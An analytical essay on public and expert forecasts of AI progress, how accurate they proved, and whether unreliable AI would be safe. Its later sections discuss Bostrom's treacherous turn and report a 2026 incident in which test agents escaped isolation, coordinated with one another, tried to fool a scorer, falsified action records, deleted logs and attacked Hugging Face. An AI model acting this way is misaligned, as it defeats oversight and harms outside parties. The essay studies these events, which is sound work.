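Other surveys have found that the American public expects fast progress. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The median respondent saw a 54% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, would exist by 2028. Machine learning researchers surveyed around that time gave much later dates.

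The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and animals, got similar results in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys. In 2023, respondents typically expected human-level AI and superintelligence within a few years.

A more recent study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026, using scenarios much like LEAP's. The public gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 18.1%, higher than the economists' 14.0% and the superforecasters' 12.6%. For the slow scenario, the public's average was 40.8%, between the economists' 38.6% and the superforecasters' 45.0%.

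The survey took eight hours on average, so the 401 members of the public who finished it were not typical of the public. As in LEAP, they were also forecasting which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, but this time they gave probabilities. Still, they gave the rapid scenario the highest probability of these three groups, which would not have happened if the public consistently expected less from AI than specialists do.

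In their scenarios, Karger and colleagues counted an AI system as having an ability only if it was as inexpensive and reliable as humans are today. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Someone certain of slow progress would therefore still expect competent AI.

A German study suggests that how the public's expectations of AI compare with experts' depends on the kind of outcome. Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts how likely 71 scenarios were within ten years (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*). On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely. But the public rated the frightening ones as more likely than the experts did, such as humans losing control or AI replacing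 human relationships, which the experts considered very unlikely. The researchers collected the answers in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT had made AI a constant subject in the news.

### Reconciling the surveys

Some of the conflict comes from differing definitions. The 2028 forecast uses Zhang and Dafoe's definition, which requires machines to beat the median human at most paid work. The 2050 forecast uses LEAP's, which requires them to beat the best tenth of professionals in every desk job and would therefore be met later. The underlying opinions may be closer together than the dates. People may also take a word such as "superintelligence" in a questionnaire to mean something quite modest. Someone who considers ChatGPT cleverer than most of their acquaintances might feel that it is already nearly superintelligent.

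The format of the question also matters. People who have no idea often answer "50%", meaning that it could go either way. In the 2018 survey, that answer would have looked like remarkable confidence that human-level machines would arrive. On LEAP's question about the best FrontierMath score, it would have looked pessimistic, because the experts' median was 75%. The public's medians on these two questions were 54% and 50%, so unsure respondents could account for much of the apparent contradiction.

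Uncertainty of this kind doesn't fully explain the gap between the public's forecasts and the experts'. LEAP's public participants gave low figures for work hours and driverless cars, with median answers far from 50%. They also gave a late year for the eight-hour question, where 50% wasn't a possible answer. On those questions, participants had a starting figure and a specific outcome to consider, and they expected less than the experts did.

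The surveys were also taken years apart. Few respondents in 2018 had seen a computer write a decent paragraph, and many were probably thinking of AI in films. By 2025, most respondents had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes, which may have made human-level AI seem further away.

The surveys are compatible if many people think of AI in two loosely connected ways. When they read about a specific task, they may think of the products they know and expect moderate improvement. When they read about machines that match or overpower humans, they may think of the AI in news stories and fiction, which could arrive at any time. Someone who thinks in both ways can forecast 2037 for an eight-hour programming task and still worry about superintelligence in the 2030s. This is a guess, because no survey described here compared the same people's answers to both kinds of question, but it would also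 fit the polls in which most Americans both distrust AI's answers and worry about AI.

### Tasks that seem to need feelings

People might also expect less of AI because they think certain work requires a mind that feels. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Subjective experience means having a point of view from which things are seen or felt, as when a person feels pain. Participants judged which of 13 tasks an AI could do at least as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience.

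| Task | Public: needs subjective experience | AI researchers: needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Act as a teacher | 38% | 23% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

For each of the 13 tasks, the public was more likely than the researchers to consider subjective experience necessary. A majority of the public considered it necessary for four tasks: the first three in the table and making a film that resonates with people. For eight others, including developing a scientific theory, a majority of the public thought AI could manage without it. There was no task for which a majority of the researchers considered it necessary.

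These answers are easy to mistake for forecasts of what AI will be able to do. For example, the belief that a good therapist must have feelings is a reason to expect that AI will never be a good therapist only for someone who also thinks machines will never have feelings.

The public and the researchers both gave 2050 as the median year by which an AI system with subjective experience is as likely as not to exist. But the public thought it more likely that this will never happen, with a median estimate of 25%, compared with 10% among the researchers. The belief that machines can't feel could therefore lower some people's expectations of AI therapists and judges. It is less likely to affect what they expect of AI in science or business, where most people don't think feelings are needed.

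## How the forecasts have turned out

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI's results on specific tests more often than they have overestimated them. But the most famous predictions that machines would soon replace people have overestimated AI's progress.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

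The table shows how likely each group considered four AI results that later happened. The first three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
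|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closer to one big surprise than to four, because faster progress in language models would have made all of them more likely. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

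The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

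A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This doesn't show that the public sample underestimated AI, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and a forecaster can score badly by expecting too much as well as too little.

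The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so the tournament doesn't show that people who worry about AI are better forecasters either.

Forecasters had similarly underestimated AI a year earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, had professional forecasters predict what the best AI score on the MATH benchmark would be in June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model then scored about 50%.

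Soon after this surprise, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year, and they turned out well. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 59% chance of a higher one. The MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile. Like many well-calibrated forecasters, he had erred in both directions, slightly overestimating progress on MATH and underestimating it on MMLU.

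### The first results from LEAP

Most of LEAP's questions are about 2027 or later, but one FrontierMath question was about the best score by the end of 2025. Participants knew that the record was 19% in April of that year. Murphy and colleagues report median forecasts of 31% for experts and 27% for the public. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, the best score was 40.7%, which was already above the public's median forecast of 38% for the end of 2027.

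Participants also gave a figure that they thought the score had a 75% chance of staying below. The median figure was 41.3% among experts, just above the actual score, and 35% among the public. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the result was still within the range they thought likely. The public's forecasts were even lower and too confident.

AI's mathematical ability then improved very quickly. In May 2026, bettors on *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year on FrontierMath's hardest tier at 4%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

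That score doesn't settle LEAP's questions about 2027 and 2030, which exclude Tier 4 and refer to the easier problems as they stood in April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the Forecasting Research Institute will pay for a test on the original set or, if that is impossible, ask independent experts. On the original set, a model would lose marks for a correct solution wherever the answer key is wrong. A forecast that now looks far too low could therefore be closer to the official result than to AI's actual ability.

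OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses. LEAP's rules allow the institute to adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that a model trained on the problems.

Experts underestimated progress in programming too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives forecasts from late 2025 for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

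The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on a test of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the article. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The median expert's forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so it was too low by about three.

The time horizon forecasts also look low. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the spring 2026 survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'. Naam's figure of 4 hours for the same model would exceed the forecasts of all three groups.

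Early results like these make forecasters seem more pessimistic than they were. When a question asks for the best score by a certain date, a model can prove a forecast too low at any time by beating it, but nobody can tell that a forecast is too high until the date arrives. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the programming test by 2030, which could still turn out to be too high. The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 doesn't have this problem because its deadline has passed.

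### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased systems had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

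International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof, but that nobody had independently verified the result and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved but calls the result controversial. The Lean version of the proof makes a mistake in the reasoning much less likely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement it proves matches the prize problem.

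In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the public and the superforecasters gave similar answers, so this is one question about ability on which the public expected about as much of AI as the experts did.

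Even if the proof is correct, the 2027 question may resolve as "no". LEAP requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Two years from the announcement would be September 2028, though the institute could endorse the proof sooner without awarding the prize.

Many participants gave low forecasts because of this delay, and their reasoning may prove right. Others did so because they thought AI could not do such creative work, or would need an entirely new design to do it. If the proof holds, this second group was wrong about AI, although they might still score well on the 2027 question.

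Participants with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. If OpenAI's proof is correct, he was wrong about which company would announce a solution first, but his estimated date was only about two months too early.

### Predictions that were too high

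Prominent people have made overly optimistic predictions about AI since the field began. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of image analysis and was wrong about the timing.

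Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. In March 2024, he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of 2025, the best system METR had measured failed about half the time on software tasks that take people five hours.

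People who remember these predictions have good reason to discount new ones. Simon and Hinton were wrong despite being among the most knowledgeable people in the world on the subject, and Musk was selling the cars he made predictions about. Members of the public can't easily check the technical arguments, but they can notice that "within five years" has often meant much longer. Adding a decade or two to the predicted dates would have been more accurate than believing them.

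Famous predictions are an unrepresentative sample of forecasts, though, just as famous chatbot mistakes are an unrepresentative sample of chatbot answers. Journalists are more likely to report that a profession is about to disappear than that a benchmark score will rise by 12 points. Also, when a predicted event doesn't happen on time, it may still happen later. By April 2025, for example, the driverless taxi company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

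LEAP's participants had the history of driverless cars in mind. One wrote that the technology had always seemed much closer than it was. The superforecasters, the most skilled forecasters, discounted the promises about driverless cars more than the public did. Their median forecast for the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 was 8%, compared with the public's 12%.

The accuracy of the forecasts has also depended on their subject. Simon, Hinton and Musk mostly predicted that machines would take over whole jobs or surpass people in everything. A program that reads scans well doesn't replace a radiologist, who also talks to other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis. The forecasts that were too low were mostly about tests with a fixed scoring rule. A person could reasonably doubt that AI will replace lawyers by 2030 and still expect it to pass almost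 any law exam.

Forecasts of test scores can also be too high. In early 2025, the median forecast of the 15 people who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%. The best score was 40.7%, below the bottom of their middle range, 52%.

### The forecasts for 2025

A larger group made much more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's review, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, covers a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group was far more optimistic about AI's abilities than LEAP's experts.

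| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. These results don't suggest that people with high expectations of AI were too optimistic, at least about test scores one year ahead. But forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, and some participants had seen a big jump in FrontierMath scores before they answered.

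The results don't support the participants' expectations for 2030 either. Those who expected human-level machines by then were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. Some people who expect them later also predict high test scores, because they think the tests are a poor measure of how close AI is to doing a person's job.

Some of the most prominent people who expected rapid AI progress overestimated it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's own forecasters each did worst on a benchmark where they had predicted faster progress than occurred, two on RE-Bench and one on SWE-bench Verified.

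The survey's largest error outside the benchmarks was its revenue forecast. The median participant expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. This underestimate is an exception to the idea that people overestimate AI's effects in the world and underestimate its test scores. Participants did overestimate public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

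### Who changed their minds

Superforecasters, who were the least accurate about AI in the 2022 tournament, have revised their views the most. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose by about 0.4 points on LEAP's ten-point scale, twice as much as the experts', while the public's barely changed. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, to "technology of the century", the level of electricity.

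The changes are modest. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. But superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates than experts for AGI and for the eight-hour software tasks, whereas in 2022 they were the more sceptical group. The two surveys had different participants, which may explain some of the reversal.

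Specialists sometimes revise their forecasts much faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes software forecasts made only a month earlier as "much too conservative". Those forecasts started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of about five hours, meaning it could complete software tasks that take people about that long half the time. The older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, though with a very wide margin of error.

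It is unclear why the public's forecasts barely changed. Many people may not have heard about the new results, since they would not notice a higher score on a mathematics benchmark when using a chatbot. Others may have heard but seen no reason to expect a larger effect on society, which was the subject of the question. Nine months is also a short time in which to revise a forecast for 2040.

There is little experimental evidence on what would change the public's expectations of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, before and after they heard arguments about the danger of advanced AI. But these people had chosen to hear about the subject, and the questions were about risk rather than what AI will be able to do.

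Experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux and by Dietvorst and colleagues showed that demonstrations can raise or lower people's expectations of a particular system, but neither team asked how good such systems would be in five years. LEAP could test whether evidence changes longer-term expectations by showing a random half of its public participants how their past forecasts turned out, then comparing the two halves' next forecasts.

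## Whether a foolish AI would be a safe one

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't settle how dangerous it will be. Someone who expects foolish machines for decades still needs a further argument to conclude that they will be harmless. People rarely spell this argument out, but it seems to need three premises:

1. An AI can do serious harm only by pursuing a goal competently.
2. Early AI systems will lack that competence.
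3. When they fail, people will see the failures and correct them.

The first two premises imply that early systems can't do serious harm. The third implies that later ones won't, because engineers would have removed the dangerous faults before the systems became competent.

### Harm without competence

In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that people worry about computers becoming too smart and taking over the world, when the real problem is that computers are too stupid and have already taken it over. He meant that computers already make decisions about people's lives, and he proposed making them more competent.

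Alan Bundy, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, thinks that dumb machines threaten individual people but not humanity (*Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, 2017). Someone who sees a program beat every human at Go may assume it is clever in other ways too, and trust such programs with work they can't do. A medical program might then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range.

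As an exception, Bundy allows that people could be stupid enough to let a dumb machine launch weapons of mass destruction. The missile defence system that Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 would have had to detect a Soviet launch and fire lasers at the missiles within seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but a human was there to prevent retaliation. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the new system would most likely start a nuclear war by mistake.

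A machine that mistakes geese for missiles isn't competently pursuing any goal, but how much harm it does depends on what people have connected it to and whether anyone has time to overrule it. So Bundy's reassurance about humanity depends on human restraint rather than the machine's stupidity.

A person who misuses the system can also supply the goal and much of the competence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training a model to refuse harmful requests can be the main defence against misuse, because the model usually knows too little about the user and what the answer is for. Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to treat AI safety like cybersecurity, as a continuous process of finding and fixing particular weaknesses.

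Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In this scenario, an AI causes a disaster by pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. But they describe only what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities, so their view is compatible with a small chance of something much worse.

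### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a good test of whether people catch and correct an AI's foolish mistakes, because a lawyer can usually check in minutes whether a case exists and has strong professional reasons to do so. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was responsible.

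Charlotin's list tripled in the little over nine months to 10 October 2026, growing by about five cases a day. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin had listed 1,352 by April 2026. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, reported 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States.

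This doesn't mean that language models had become less accurate. OpenAI's tests suggest that errors became rarer in 2026, but if errors per filing halve while six times as many filings use AI, the number of errors still triples. Judges may also have become better at spotting invented cases. The list is partly crowd-sourced, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), so wider publicity could have brought in more reports. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the list, because it leaves out accurate filings and false ones that no court noticed.

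The same article quotes a January ruling by Linda Kevins, a New York judge, who warned that these blunders waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side. They may also damage the reputations of judges to whom the filings attribute bogus opinions. So a foolish AI can do harm, but nothing in the list contradicts Bundy's view that its mistakes threaten individuals rather than humanity.

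The list is more damaging to the premise that people will correct visible failures. Courts corrected the mistakes they found, but other lawyers kept making similar ones. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls having "naively assumed" that the first widely publicised case, in 2023, would stop other professionals from making similar mistakes. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

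An invented citation also looks real until someone searches for it, and a lawyer who uses AI to save time is tempted to skip the search.

### Present mistakes as evidence about later systems

Early AI may lack competence, but systems built only a year later may not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize this possibility in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central claim is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it. The summary opens with the observation that AI systems struggled with basic reasoning only two years earlier.

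Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the systems of 2025 were shallow. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in repetitive loops while playing a simple Pokémon game, and that models struggled with clock faces and calendars that most ten-year-olds can read. But they point out that the field is making progress, and conclude that it isn't clear how long the shallowness will last.

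That modest conclusion doesn't imply that the shallowness will end soon, and one of their own examples suggests that some weaknesses last. In 2022, researchers found a predictable series of moves that made KataGo, one of the world's best Go players, blunder in a way that even an amateur wouldn't. Two years later, engineers still couldn't make it robust against such attacks.

The KataGo example supports the expectation that AI will keep making silly mistakes, but it gives little reason to think AI will be safe. KataGo would still have beaten almost anyone who didn't know the trick. A lasting weakness protects people only if they find it and have a chance to use it. Researchers had that chance with KataGo because they could play it as often as they liked without risk.

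An argument based on AI's current weaknesses can go out of date, and Bundy's 2017 article is an example. He pointed out that each of the most successful AI systems, such as Deep Blue, could do only one thing. He expected machines to gradually become competent in more areas while staying "incredibly dumb everywhere else". A single language model can now write software, translate and do advanced mathematics, so narrowness is no longer much of a reason to dismiss AI.

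### Bostrom's argument

Domingos wanted to make stupid machines more competent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that this remedy may work well for years and so teach people a lesson that later fails. A passage from the book, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, imagines how this could happen:

1. Companies and armies put AI into vehicles and weapons. It mostly works, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians.
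2. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AI, and many people call for smarter systems.
3. Engineers build them, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, on the basis of real data, that smarter AI is safer.
4. Researchers develop a much more general AI and test it in a closed environment. The smarter they make it, the better it behaves.
5. Anyone who is still worried has a weak case, because earlier alarms were false, the safety record is good and large industries want to go ahead.
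6. The researchers let the AI out, and the result is a catastrophe.

Bostrom explains the last step, which comes after everything has gone well, by arguing that an AI with aims its makers would reject may do best by cooperating while they can still stop it. Once it is strong enough to resist them, cooperation no longer serves its aims. He calls this change the "treacherous turn".

If he is right, good behaviour in a test may be almost no evidence that an AI has good aims. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that it does. A pass leaves that chance at 50% if an AI with bad aims would also pass every time, but raises it to 67% if such an AI would fail half the time. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often an AI with bad aims would fail.

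The turn doesn't have to involve deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Tests at the earlier stage would have found no hidden plan, because none existed yet.

Bostrom suggests that an AI might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers think they have learned something and trust the next design more. This makes his argument harder to test. If dangerous aims are consistent with both good behaviour and harmless-looking failures, it isn't clear what observation would be evidence against them.

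He accepts that weak systems mostly do harm through errors and that greater intelligence reduces those errors, but he denies that systems must keep getting safer as they get smarter. The story shows only that a good safety record wouldn't rule out a point at which smarter systems become more dangerous, not that such a point exists.

### Whether dangerous systems would give a warning

An obvious reply to Bostrom is that AI improves gradually, so a system with bad aims would probably reveal them while it was still too weak to do much damage. The Alignment Forum page *Treacherous Turn* quotes a 2016 objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. People sometimes call the alternative to a treacherous turn a "sordid stumble", in which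 the AI reveals its bad aims before it can hide them well.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about systems that lack common sense. A company would try an AI on less important work before trusting it with anything important, and a system that took its orders too literally would fail those trials. This is a good reply to stories about a machine that causes a disaster through a crude misunderstanding, but it is less convincing for the AI with the unhappy sponsor, which does well in every early trial.

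An AI with uneven abilities is more likely to make a revealing mistake. It could be expert at breaking into computers but poor at judging what its overseers can see, and would then leave plenty of evidence. But that evidence is a useful warning only if someone notices and understands it in time to act. There may not be much time when companies release new models every few months.

### The attack on Hugging Face

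One such warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular weakness to break into a piece of software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the messages and reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Together the agents reached several milestones that the investigators think even a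 long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

The agents also badly misunderstood their situation. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, which the benchmark's developers estimate is true of 30% to 40% of its target programs. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

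They spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and found no general way to do so in the period the investigators studied. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most of them would have had little reason to attack if they had known there was no check. Their mistake therefore helped cause the harm, although they also needed skill to carry out the attack.

Some of their attempts at concealment were also foolish. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to hide their reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. Some deleted log files even after correctly concluding that these were not the real record.

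Misunderstanding explains only part of what the agents did wrong. The instructions clearly allowed them to use only the intended weakness, and their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Better knowledge of the scorer might have prevented this particular attack, but it would not have made the agents obey the rules.

### How visible the failure was

OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

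People also misread the warning at first. After OpenAI's initial disclosure, The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Weeks later, the investigators said that the agents already had the answers and were trying to fool the scorer. A company that accepted the first explanation might have focused on protecting answer keys.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The agents missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. Unreliable AI is therefore a safety problem in another way, because people increasingly need AI to help them supervise AI.

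OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring and its isolation of models under test in response to the failure. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and it wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst. Developers evidently get warnings, but they don't yet have a dependable way to learn from them.

### Larger dangers

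The July incident is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom describes. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether their behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it arose in training. OpenAI had also removed some safeguards for the test, and Forlini reports that it let some agents use far more computation than its public products allow.

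The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also wrote down their plans where investigators could later read them. In these respects, the incident looks more like a blunder than a treacherous turn.

But the agents' clumsiness didn't stop them. Their activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs ended for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. Agents with the same abilities might have been harder to discover if they had been trying to deceive people rather than a scorer. The report doesn't estimate how likely that is.

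### When unreliability protects people

How much unreliability limits harm depends largely on what happens after a failure. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, and any failure alerts someone who stops the agent. The plan succeeds only about 12% of the time. Now suppose nobody notices failed attempts and the agent can keep trying without penalty. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries.

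The Hugging Face attack was closer to the second case. Once one agent had found a way to extract data and another had reproduced it, hundreds more could use it, so the group didn't need every agent to be reliable. Similarly, a criminal who can run a model repeatedly until something works doesn't need every run to succeed.

The argument that a foolish AI would be safe is most convincing for a secret attempt to take control of a company or a country. Because discovery could end such an attempt, it probably requires sustained competence, and an AI that makes frequent, obvious mistakes would be unlikely to succeed. But serious harm can also come from accidents that require no such competence, such as a false missile warning, and from misuse, where a person can supply whatever skill the AI lacks.

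Even when unreliability protects people, the protection may not last. If the agent's chance of completing each step rises from 90% to 99%, the 20-step plan succeeds about 82% of the time instead of 12%. One generation of agents failing is therefore weak evidence that the next would fail too. Companies also have commercial reasons to make this improvement, since customers want agents that can finish long jobs without supervision.
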